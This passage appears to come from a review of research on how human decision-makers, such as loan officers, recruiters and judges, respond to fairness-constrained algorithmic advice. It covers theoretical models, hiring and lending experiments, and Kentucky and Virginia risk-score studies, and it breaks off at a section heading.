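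Other researchers have designed advice around people's behaviour. The *Management Science* survey explains that a policy that would be optimal if people followed it can perform badly when they follow it only sometimes. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2024), which the survey includes, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet therefore compute recommendations that allow for departures. They aim to improve performance rather than fairness. *Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) applies a similar idea to unequal outcomes. It proposes a method that compares people's observed decisions with fairer ones and turns the differences into recommendations people can understand.

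The opposite one-sided approach changes the human process without giving anyone advice. In *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making*, Valera, Singla and Gomez Rodriguez (2018) use an algorithm to assign cases to judges so that the decisions are as accurate as possible while meeting a fairness constraint. Each judge still decides in the same way. Neither Valera and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues attempt a full joint optimisation, which would choose the advice and the assignment of cases together.

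### An unprejudiced officer can still discriminate

Ge and colleagues allow for every pattern of compliance but do not need to explain why officers would adopt any of them. Prejudice is an obvious explanation for following advice selectively, but *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2017) identifies another that involves no prejudice. Its model satisfies equalised odds, and the decision-maker sees the model's output and the applicant's group and cares only about making successful decisions.

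Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants. In both groups, a model recommends 75% of the people who would repay and 25% of those who would default.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 60 |
| Recommended | 45 | 55 |
| of whom would repay | 30 | 45 |
| Chance that a recommended applicant repays | 67% | 82% |

A recommended applicant's odds of repaying still depend on their group. By Bayes' rule, these odds are the group's original odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Equalised odds makes the evidence equally strong for both groups, here 75 ÷ 25 = 3. Group 0's odds therefore rise from 40:60 to 2:1, and group 1's rise from 60:40 to 4.5:1. The ratio between the groups' odds is unchanged, and an officer who knows the groups' repayment rates can use this difference when deciding.

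How an officer uses the model's recommendation depends on the cost of a default. Without the model, an officer who lends only if the chance of repayment is at least 75% approves nobody, because neither group as a whole reaches that level. With the model, this officer approves the recommended applicants in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Among people who would repay, the approval rate is now 75% in group 1 and zero in group 0, so a fair model has created a gap of 75 percentage points.

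Another officer needs only a 50% chance of repayment to approve a loan. Before the model, this officer approved everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, a gap of 100 percentage points. With the model, the officer follows every recommendation in both groups and the gap disappears. The two officers get the same advice and hold the same beliefs about the groups, and differ only in how bad a default is for them, which depends partly on the bank's incentives.

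Morgan and Pass prove that some set of costs and benefits always rewards discrimination, unless the groups have nearly equal repayment rates or the model can predict perfectly. The result also holds for approximate versions of both fairness conditions. Their summary that a rational decision-maker "is forced to be discriminatory" is stronger than the theorem, because the officer who needs a 50% chance of repayment is rational and does not discriminate. The theorem guarantees that some possible officer would have a reason to discriminate, but not that a given bank employs such an officer.

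The result also requires the officer to know the applicant's group. Morgan and Pass note that any rule based only on the model's output preserves equalised odds. A bank could therefore preserve equalised odds by hiding group membership from its officers, if it could also remove the names, addresses and interviews that reveal it. Doing so would change the workflow, and therefore the social side of the system.

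### Hiding group membership from the model

Morgan and Pass's officer has accurate beliefs about the groups. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, instead model a decision-maker with biased beliefs and show that withholding group membership from the algorithm can then widen the disparity in final decisions.

A model that ignores group membership cannot correct a mistaken belief about how the groups differ. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 repay their loans. A loan officer is right about group 1 but believes that only 50% of group 0 repay. If the model uses group membership, it predicts repayment rates of 70% and 80%, and an officer who trusts it drops the mistaken belief. If the model ignores group membership and has no other information, it predicts 75% for everybody. The officer expected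 an average of 65%, so the prediction is evidence that applicants are safer than expected, but it contains no information about the difference between the groups. The officer might reasonably add ten points to both estimates and arrive at 60% for group 0 and 90% for group 1.

| | Model uses group membership | Model ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the model's predictions | 10 points | 0 points |
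| Gap in the officer's estimates afterwards | 10 points | 30 points |

If the bank lends to anyone with at least a 65% chance of repaying, the officer with the less equal predictions approves both groups, while the officer with the equal predictions refuses everyone in group 0. Ignoring group membership would narrow the gap if the model's predictions took effect automatically, but it widens the gap when a biased officer is involved.

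Gillis and colleagues also prove that the usual trade-off between accuracy and equality can reverse. Dropping group membership normally reduces accuracy somewhat but narrows the gap. In the example, it reduces accuracy and widens the gap, because the officer ends up wrong by ten points for both groups.

More accurate information helps only if the bias is a mistake that the officer is willing to correct. An officer who simply prefers group 1 may refuse group 0 whatever the prediction, and one who is certain that group 0 defaults more often will not learn from the model either. The model's predictions also have to be sound. If the bank's records understate how often group 0 repays, predictions that use group membership will seem to support the officer's prejudice. Gillis and colleagues followed the theory with a laboratory experiment.

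Their advice is compatible with Morgan and Pass's because the two concern different parts of the process. A bank can let the model use group membership and still conceal it from officers. If officers will see it anyway, the bank has to find out whether they hold mistaken beliefs that the model could correct, or accurate beliefs that give them a reason to discriminate.

### Combining two sources of error

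The usual reason for keeping an officer in the process is that a person may notice things the model misses. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study when a person and an algorithm together make fewer errors on average than either alone, which they call complementarity. They divide cases into types, each with a human error rate and an algorithmic one. The combined error rate for each type is a weighted average of the two, with weights representing how much the person relies on their own judgement.

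If the weight is the same for every type of case, complementarity is impossible, because the overall error is then a weighted average of the person's and the algorithm's overall errors and cannot be lower than both. This is a problem for the most hopeful case for fairness, in which officers follow the advice equally often for everyone. Equal compliance reliably shrinks the gap, but it cannot make decisions more accurate than the better source alone. To beat both, officers have to rely on the model where it is stronger and on themselves where they are, so if the model's strengths differ by group, their compliance will too.

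Donahue and colleagues also prove that complementarity cannot reduce errors for every type of case compared with the unaided person. If the algorithm were better on every type, the person could not improve on it, so a combination that beats both must include some type on which the person was already better. They write in their introduction that at least one group does worse than before, which is more than they prove. An officer who always chose the more accurate source would leave that group's error rate unchanged.

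Differences in error between groups can also grow. In one of their examples with three types of case, the largest difference between types is 0.80 for the person, 0.83 for the algorithm and 0.84 for the two together, even though the combination has the lowest average error. That increase is tiny, but the same framework allows much larger ones. If officers err on 30% of cases in each group and a model errs on 10% in each, neither has a gap between groups. But if the officers trust the model only for group 1, the error rates become 30% for group 0 and 10% for group 1. Researchers have found similar effects when they combine automated predictors.

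This cannot happen if, of the two types with the highest and lowest combined error, the person is at least as accurate as the algorithm on one and the algorithm is at least as accurate as the person on the other. The combined difference then cannot exceed the larger of the two original differences. A bank could check this condition before adopting a model if it knew which types would end up at the extremes. In the example of the 30% and 10% error rates, the condition fails because the model is more accurate for both groups.

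### Responses outside the models

Ge et al. and Donahue et al. both assume that the combined result lies between what the person would have done alone and what the algorithm recommends. In the compliance model, an officer who rejects the advice goes back to the old approval rate. But the resentful officers at the third hypothetical bank approved 30 applicants in group b, fewer than either the 35 they approved before or the 50 the algorithm recommended. No compliance function can produce that number, so a guarantee that covers every compliance function does not protect applicants from a backlash.

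This matters most for robust advice, which is meant to work without designers knowing how people will respond. Designers still need to know that the advice will not worsen people's own judgement, and past decisions cannot show this because officers made them without advice. Donahue and colleagues' version of the assumption also excludes some good outcomes. An officer who disagrees with a recommendation might reopen the file and find a fact that neither the officer nor the model had used, leading to a better decision than either would have made alone.

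## Experiments that vary the fairness of the advice

Experiments let researchers observe how people respond to advice, rather than assume it as they must in a model. In the most useful design, all participants do the same task for the same pay, and researchers randomly assign who sees the fairer output. The human side stays the same, so any systematic difference in final decisions comes from the output. This design therefore directly tests the strong reading.

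### Shortlists with a fixed share of women

One simple constraint on a hiring tool fixes the share of women on the shortlist. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) gave such lists to more than 4,900 American crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. Each participant saw eight fictional candidates for one of 14 professions and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned men's and women's names to the profiles at random, so neither sex was better qualified on average. In each profession, 100 people saw two women and six men, 100 saw four of each, and 100 saw six women and two men.

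Participants who ignore gender will still vary in how many women they choose. Of the 70 ways to pick four people from a list of four women and four men, one includes no women, 16 include one, 36 include two, 16 include three and one includes all four. Among 100 such participants, only one or two should pick four women. Peng and colleagues counted a clear departure from this pattern as bias.

| Profession | Women in the US workforce | Women among the four choices, balanced list |
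|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 3.5% | 50% |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5.3% | 47% |
| Software engineer | 19.3% | 53% |
| Urologist | 8.7% | 47% (clear departure) |
| Dermatologist | 48.9% | 45% (clear departure) |
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57.0% | 60% (clear departure) |
| Nanny | 94.0% | 58% (clear departure) |

In 10 of the 14 professions, including plumbing, a gender-balanced list led to balanced choices, so the constraint worked fully. It worked only partly for obstetricians and nannies. Of the 100 participants who chose obstetricians, 16 picked four women. Most of the preference for women in these two professions came from female participants, and it persisted regardless of the list's gender mix.

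The evidence of bias is weaker for urologists. Nearly all of the departure from the expected distribution comes from six participants who chose no women, when one or two would be expected to do so. That is a small group to rely on in a study that tested 14 professions.

Participants' first choices did not clearly depart from an even split between men and women in any profession. Peng and colleagues suggest that people pick their favourite on objective grounds and fall back on gender when the remaining candidates are hard to tell apart. This may be true for nannies, where women received 53% of first choices and 58% of all four choices. But for obstetricians the figures were 59% and 60%, so the preference was about as strong in the first choice but harder to detect from one pick per person.

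In some professions, the choices balanced out only because male and female participants leaned in opposite directions. An all-male or all-female hiring panel might therefore have brought back a gap that did not appear in the full sample.

A shortlist is also harder to override than advice. Anyone who picks four people from a list of six women and two men has to pick at least two women, whereas a loan officer can disregard a recommendation. Peng and colleagues add that employers could rarely draw up a balanced list of plumbers, because so few plumbers are women.

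### Moving women up the list

A fair ranking keeps every candidate on the list and changes only the order, so employers can undo its effect by reading the whole list. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, asked 1,079 crowd workers to act as employers on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The study used three real lists from the site, each with seven men and three women, but replaced the names. Participants chose four people, in order of preference, for each of three jobs.

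One group of participants saw the website's own order, in which most of the women were in the bottom half. A second group saw a random order. A third saw a ranking produced by a fairness rule developed for LinkedIn's recruiting search, with women in second, fourth and sixth place. The table gives women's share of the choices. Women made up 30% of each list, so equal selection rates would give them 30% of the choices.

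| | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving work: first choices | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving work: all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing: first choices | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing: all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping: first choices | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping: all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

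For moving work, these shares mean that participants chose 31% of the women and 44% of the men when they saw TaskRabbit's order, and 38% of the women and 41% of the men when they saw the fair order. The gap in final decisions therefore shrank from 13 percentage points to 3. Nobody had trained the participants or changed their task, so this result contradicts the strong reading if "fail" means that the gap does not shrink.

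The fair order changed the lists much more than it changed participants' choices. Women's average share of the top four places rose 42 points, from 8% in TaskRabbit's order to 50% in the fair order, but their share of all four choices for moving work rose by only 5 points. Participants could see all ten candidates on one screen, which made it easy to choose someone lower down. The fair order always put a man at the top, yet more than a quarter of first choices went to women.

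The near-parity for moving work also comes from averaging three very different lists. With the fair order, women received 45.5% of the four choices from the list where they had the stronger records, but only 18.4% and 21.6% from the other two. An employer using only one list would not have come close to equal selection rates.

Much of the improvement did not require a fairness rule. Random order alone produced 4.0 of the 5.2 points that women gained across all four choices for moving work. TaskRabbit's order had disadvantaged women, and almost any order that did not put them near the bottom would have helped.

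In event staffing, participants chose women and men at almost the same rate when they saw TaskRabbit's order, and the fair order put women about 5 points ahead. In shopping, women were 3 points behind with TaskRabbit's order and nearly 6 points ahead with the fair one. If the goal is equal selection rates, the constraint overshot in both jobs.

Participants' own ideas of fairness may explain why TaskRabbit's order did so little damage in these jobs. Sühr and colleagues read a sample of 100 of the longer written explanations and found that about 12% described deliberately trying to balance men and women. Some participants admitted favouring one sex for one job and making up for it in another. If employers already balance their choices, a constraint with the same aim can correct little.

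Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works less well where employers have a persistent gender preference, as for moving work. Their figures support a narrower claim, because women ended with their lowest share in moving work but also gained the most there. A better measure of the preference comes from a version in which the researchers swapped every candidate's sex, so that three men competed with seven women. With the fair order, the men received 30.9% of all four choices for moving work, compared with 28.5% for women with the same records. In event staffing, the men received 27.6% and the women 32.4%. The fairness constraint partly worked in every job, but it helped the minority sex more in jobs that employers associated with that sex.

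### Fair and discriminatory advice for professionals

The experiment closest to the example of the bank and its loan officers comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Germany and Italy.

The applicants were 528 members of the public whose performance on two tasks the researchers had already measured, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The applicants had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to pay back on a small loan that had tripled in value. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose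 one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals chose without advice. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans more mildly. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

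Removing two inputs is a weaker measure than a fairness constraint, because the remaining inputs, such as income, can still produce unequal recommendations. The team had first tried software that corrects a model for bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality together. Even the simpler method reduced accuracy from about 92% to 85%.

Without advice, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. According to the conference paper, the preference for women disappeared when they had advice from the fair model, but a summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the model reduced gender bias without eliminating it. The fair model did not change the German professionals' bias against Italians.

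The discriminatory model made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The conference paper reports that the model also turned the overall preference for women into discrimination against them, but the full report by Gaudeul and colleagues describes a smaller preference for women overall, with a reversal among male professionals.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Afterwards they rated the two as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which one they were using. This weakens the case for relying on human oversight and strengthens the case for constraining the model, because if people do not filter out biased advice, removing the bias beforehand protects applicants.

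Neither model had much influence on individual choices. Even when the grades differed most, professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. Suppose they followed the advice in a share p of cases and otherwise picked the recommended applicant half the time. Then:

p + (1 − p) ÷ 2 = 0.55, so p = 0.1

If the advice decided only one choice in ten, and did so equally for everyone, it should have removed about a tenth of any existing bias, but the change in gender bias was much larger. The original preference for women may have been so small that chance explains part of the change. Or the presentation may have mattered more than the recommendations. Participants with the fair model saw a table that listed gender as irrelevant, and the researchers had told them that relying on the model would prevent discrimination. If those messages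 made people think about gender, a bank that installed the same model without any explanation might see little change in bias.

Paying the professionals by results did not get them to follow the advice either. Those advised by the fair model chose borrowers who returned an average of 107 points on a loan of 100. They would have received 115 if they had always followed the advice. Professionals without advice received 109, no better than choosing at random.

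### When equal advice produces unequal estimates

The laboratory experiment in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* tests the theory that withholding group membership from a model can widen the gap in people's judgements. Its 1,241 participants, recruited online, earned money for accurately guessing how well other people had done on a short mathematics test. They saw each test-taker's gender, age and education, along with an average score for a set of earlier test-takers, which stood in for the algorithm. Some participants saw an average for men and women combined, while others saw an average for only the test-taker's own sex.

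Women had scored higher than men on average, but participants who saw the combined average estimated that women had done worse. Among those who saw separate averages for men and women, the gap in estimates was indistinguishable from zero. Advice that favoured women therefore led to more equal estimates than advice that made no distinction between men and women.

These figures reflect the actual mix of test-takers, in which fewer women than men had a four-year degree. Participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to scores for each sex, which lowered their estimates for women as a group. Gillis and colleagues also compared men and women with the same mix of ages and education. In that comparison, participants who had the combined average gave both sexes similar estimates, while those who had separate averages rated women higher. The latter group's estimates were more accurate,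 but they differed more between men and women with similar profiles.

The result therefore depends on the definition of fairness. If fairness requires equal averages across the whole population, the separate averages succeeded and the combined average failed, but the combined average succeeded if fairness requires similar estimates for people with similar profiles. The experiment supports the theory only loosely, because the theory assumes a mistaken belief about women themselves and the participants' mistake seems to have been about education. Gillis and colleagues call the results preliminary.

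### Showing a score or withholding it

Some experiments compare people who see an algorithm's score with people who see none, so they cannot isolate the effect of a fairness constraint.

For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job in the United States. They then paid 507 people in the technology industry, most with hiring experience, to rate applicants out of 100. Each evaluator read the interview answers and short profiles of two men and two women. One group also saw a score from a commercial AI tool, which gave men and women similar marks on average. Another group saw neither the score nor the applicants' names.

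Without the AI score, evaluators who saw names gave men 2.9 points more than women. The gap was 1.1 points with the AI score and 0.2 points without names. Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI score closed the gender gap, but the fall from 2.9 to 1.1 could easily be due to chance. The AI score made a statistically clear difference only at the 90th percentile of ratings. That result matters for hiring because employers interview the highest-rated applicants, but it is weaker evidence than a gap that clearly closes on average.

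Only 8% of evaluators' ratings were within five points of the tool's score, and evaluators were more likely to rate women below that score than they did men. This is consistent with people taking some notice of equal scores but keeping some of their old preference, so that the equality in the scores carries over only partly to their ratings.

Telling applicants about the tool also changed who applied. In an earlier stage, Avery and colleagues told some of the 726 people who had expressed interest in the job that AI would assess their interview answers, and told the others that a hiring team would. Being told about AI raised the share of women who completed the application by about 18 percentage points, from 52%, and lowered the share of men who did so by about 13 points, from 60%. In surveys, women in the industry expected more bias from human recruiters than from AI. A company that measures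 the final-decision gap only among completed applications would miss this effect.

Showing everyone the same score can also create a gap. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), participants used the same risk score differently depending on the defendant's race. Sühr and colleagues cite it as evidence that a tool meant to make decisions more objective can lead to unequal outcomes when biased users are free to reject its advice. In Ge and colleagues' model, such selective compliance can make fair advice harmful. Green and Chen's experiment shows one way a fairness constraint can fail, but it did not compare a constrained score with an unconstrained one.

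### Do preferences interact with the constraint?

Several of these experiments found that people's preferences affected the outcome, but the conditional reading holds only if preferences change the size of the constraint's effect. If participants always choose 10 percentage points more women than the shortlist contains, the effects of the preference and the constraint are additive. The preference for female obstetricians may have had an additive effect, since it appeared with every mix of candidates.

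The Joint Research Centre's experiment provides a more direct test, because participants stated their preferences before making any choices. People who said they favoured women or Italians chose them more often, and this relationship was about equally strong without advice, with the fair model and with the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues take this as reassuring evidence that fair advice does not help people discriminate more precisely. Additive effects would produce the same pattern, so it also counts against the conditional reading. But if the advice determined only one choice in ten, it could have weakened the influence of preferences by only about a tenth, and an experiment of this size might miss such a small change.

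The results of the ranking experiment are similarly unclear. The fair order raised women's share of all four choices by 5.2 percentage points for moving work, 4.4 for shopping and 2.5 for event staffing, but the differences between jobs were not statistically clear in every test.

The best hint that the effect of advice depends on who receives it comes from the evaluators of web developers. Among those who believed that men are better at the job, the gap between men's and women's ratings was 5.6 points without the AI score and 0.6 with it. Among the others, it was 1.6 without the score and 1.3 with it. This is roughly what Gillis and colleagues' theory predicts, since information can correct only those who hold a mistaken belief. However, Avery and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and a rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that the difference between the two groups'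 responses could be due to chance. The experiments give stronger evidence that fairer outputs can narrow a gap without any change to the human process than they do that the size of the effect depends on people's preferences.

### Crowd workers, professionals and pay

Crowd workers are cheap to recruit in large numbers, but they differ from recruiters in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Sühr and colleagues' participants spent an average of six minutes on three hiring decisions and a survey. People in a hurry may rely on the order of a list more than a recruiter would, which would make a fair ranking look more effective than it is. The instructions may have increased this reliance by explaining that the algorithm had seen each candidate's full résumé. But a recruiter who has to search through hundreds of profiles may depend on the order even more than someone who sees ten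 on one screen.

An experiment can recruit professionals and still be unrealistic. The human resources staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had to predict how many sums a stranger could do in five minutes, and their experience was little help. But recruiting professionals did reveal differences that a general sample would hide. Without advice, the banking staff did not discriminate by gender or nationality and gave more weight to income, while the human resources staff gave income no weight. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Crowd workers have no employer in this sense, so an experiment with them cannot measure that pressure.

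Incentives varied widely. Peng and colleagues paid people for their time, and the friend who needed a plumber was fictional. Sühr and colleagues promised a 15-cent bonus if a company hired someone the participant had recommended, then paid it to everyone. Gillis and colleagues paid for accurate guesses, and Gaudeul and colleagues paid for successful choices, though the sums were only a few euros. Avery and colleagues paid a fixed $20 but told evaluators, truthfully, that their ratings would help decide who moved on to the next stage.

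None of these schemes reproduces the bank officer's one-sided incentive to avoid defaults. Participants in the experiments could favour a disadvantaged candidate at little or no cost to themselves, so fair advice probably looks more effective there than it would be for a loan officer whose manager reviews every default.

The participants also had no established way of working, unlike the officers who kept to their cutoff of 620. The researchers designed the task, and most participants first saw it that day. A narrower gap under these conditions refutes the claim that people always cancel out a fairness constraint, but it is weaker evidence about an office where staff have settled habits and see the same kind of case every week.

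## Court studies of judges and risk scores

Unlike the decision-makers in the experiments, American judges have settled habits and real power over people's liberty, and in many states they face elections. Many courts give judges a risk score, which estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and some add a recommendation. The tools in these studies had no formal fairness constraint. They applied a uniform rule, so everyone with the same score got the same recommendation. The studies therefore test a related claim, that defendants with the same score are still treated alike once judges have used their discretion. The difference matters because a uniform rule can itself produce a racial gap in recommendations if one group has higher scores on average, whereas demographic parity would have removed that gap before the judges made their decisions.

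### The same score with a new recommendation

In Kentucky in 2011, a court employee interviewed each arrested person and telephoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail, which the defendant has to pay to leave jail. The employee calculated a score from 0 to 24 by adding points for 12 yes-or-no questions, most of them about the person's criminal record. A pending case, for example, added seven points. The judge heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

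That June, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It did not change the score and made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. Following the recommendation would have required a large change, because 90% of cases had low or moderate scores but judges had set no money bail in only 32%.

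Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 bail decisions to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. The first design compares changes over time between two groups of defendants. High-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after the law, so any change in their treatment indicates what would have happened to the others anyway. Their treatment barely changed, while the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. This design assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Albright could do little to check this with less than three months of data from before the law.

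The second design compares defendants on either side of the cutoff. After the law, those who scored just below 14 were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those who scored just above it. The recommendation cannot explain the whole gap, because the label also changes from "moderate" to "high" at the cutoff and more of the people above it have felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.1 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 7.6 percentage points for the recommendation, almost half of the 16% rate among defendants who scored 14.

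The law required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had already used in about 81% of cases. Some of the 7.6 points therefore comes from judges who were hearing the level for the first time, and correcting for this reduces the estimate to 6.2 points. A revised version of the paper (Albright, 2025) gives the effect on these borderline cases as 30–40% rather than 50%.

### Who gets the blame for a release

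If a recommendation only conveyed information, it should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. Albright argues that it also changed the consequences of a mistake for the judge. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Kentucky's judges are elected, so they have a reason to avoid mistakes that voters can see. When the recommendation is to release, they can deflect blame by pointing out that the legislature advised it.

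In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail if:

P(detention) × cost of detention < P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct

The left side is the expected damage to the judge's reputation from setting money bail, which leads to detention if the defendant can't pay. The right side is the expected damage from not setting it. In the model, nobody blames a judge who set money bail for what the defendant does later.

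Suppose that money bail would lead to detention half the time, with a loss to the judge of 1, and that the defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, with a loss of 4. The expected loss is 0.5 for money bail and 0.8 for release, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation halves the judge's blame for misconduct, the expected loss for release falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the risk and the judge's estimate of it have not changed.

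Albright supports this with cases in which any judge would already have known that the defendant was low risk, because the defendant faced only a misdemeanour charge and had a score of zero. The share of these defendants who avoided money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. This counts against the idea that recommendations work only by informing judges, but it does not establish that blame was the reason. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because an override required them to give a reason. Albright is also cautious, saying in an interview for *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that some of the blame for a lenient choice "may go to the legislature".

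A second hint comes from Virginia, whose courts adopted a risk tool for sentencing sex offenders in the early 2000s. The tool could only authorise longer sentences, for those with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that sentences for sex offenders nevertheless became shorter on average, because judges became more lenient towards those with low scores. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from a political backlash. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whose crimes featured in attack advertisements in the 1980s. They also consider whether the tool convinced judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than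 they had thought, but find this explanation less satisfying because the tool only ranked offenders and gave no reoffending rates.

If blame-shifting is real, the technical and social parts of a system are harder to separate, because the recommendation, a technical part, would have worked by changing the judge's incentives. In the earlier notation, a change in t also changed s. Blame-shifting also suggests a remedy for the loan officer who refuses applicants for fear of being blamed for defaults. If the bank promised to take responsibility for any loan its model recommended, the officer might override the model less often, even with the same opinion of the applicants.

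### One rule and a wider racial gap

Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. The table shows how much more often white defendants avoided money bail than black defendants did.

| | Racial gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before the law | 1.4 |
| After the law, if the recommendation had decided every case | 3.3 |
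| After the law, as observed | 9.3 |

The middle row is the gap in the advice itself, calculated as if every low-risk or moderate-risk defendant avoided money bail and every high-risk defendant had to pay it. Black defendants had higher scores on average (6.4 against 5.3), so more of them fell outside the recommendation. If judges had followed the advice at random and equally often for both groups, the final gap would have been between 1.4 and 3.3 points. The observed gap was nearly three times the upper figure, which points to selective compliance.

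Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. A smaller part seems to have come from individual judges following the recommendation for white defendants and ignoring it for black ones. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. Judges who saw more black defendants changed their behaviour less, with a response about 4 points smaller for every 10 points by which their share of black defendants was higher. Stevenson had reached a similar conclusion in a 2018 study of the same law, in which the change in racial disparities disappeared after allowing each court to respond differently.

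This can happen even if every judge treats both groups alike. In a made-up example, two counties each have 100 defendants who qualify for the recommendation. The first has 80 white and 20 black defendants, and its judge releases an additional 20% of each group. The second has 20 white and 80 black defendants, and its judge releases an additional 5% of each. Across both counties, 17 of the 100 white defendants benefit (16 in the first county and 1 in the second), but only 8 of the 100 black defendants do (4 in each). Concealing defendants' race from these judges would not change the result.

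Albright interprets this to mean that the recommendation gives judges less political cover in racially mixed places. In the model, if the recommendation reduced the cost of misconduct only from 4 to 3, the expected cost of release would be 0.6 and the judge would still set money bail. This interpretation fits the data, but other explanations might too. Counties with more black defendants also tend to be more urban, and the link between defendants' race and judges' response was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether a county was rural. The outline of the 2025 revision lists no analysis by race, so these findings rest on the 2024 version.

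The Kentucky evidence gives little support to the strong reading. There was no fairness constraint that could fail, and the human process changed because the law required judges to consider the risk level and explain their overrides. Whether the policy failed also depends on the measure. The racial gap grew, which is the worst of the three kinds of failure, but black defendants were more likely to avoid money bail than before. A policy that benefited nobody would have produced a smaller gap.

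The conditional reading has more support. The same recommendation had a larger effect in some courtrooms than in others, and this difference, rather than the advice itself, produced most of the gap. The mining studies offered only indirect evidence of this kind of interaction between technology and people. But judges were not randomly assigned to counties, so the records cannot identify which feature of the judges or their surroundings mattered. The explanation based on political cover was also proposed after the result was known, which is a general weakness of the conditional reading. A stronger test would be to use a county's politics to predict, before the recommendation takes effect, which judges will comply.

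### When overrides protect people from the tool

Judges' departures from the recommendation widened a gap in Kentucky but narrowed one under a second Virginia tool, used for people convicted of non-violent felonies. The state wanted to keep more low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, so the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration for anyone whose score fell below a cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended it, and their use of the tool seemed to decline over time.

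Many of the judges' departures from the tool's recommendations involved young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation, and compared this with the tool's actual effect on defendants under 23, relative to older ones.

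| | Effect of the tool, as observed | If judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being locked up | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Length of sentence | 12% longer | 53% longer |

Because judges overrode the tool, it had only about a quarter of its potential effect on young people's sentences. If the aim is to predict crime, these overrides were errors, and they help explain why Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. But judges also weighed how much blame a young person deserves, which the tool did not measure. Someone who wanted to prevent a gap between age groups would count the overrides as a success.

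Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities in sentencing statewide, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for black defendants. But disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges there were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores.

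In Kentucky, by contrast, the judges who saw the most black defendants responded least. Full compliance there would have produced a much smaller racial gap than the one that emerged. In Virginia, the simulation suggests that full compliance might have slightly increased racial disparities, although this result is not robust. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Getting judges to follow a tool therefore helps a disadvantaged group only if the tool treats that group better than the judges do.

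### Replacing Virginia's tool with a fair one

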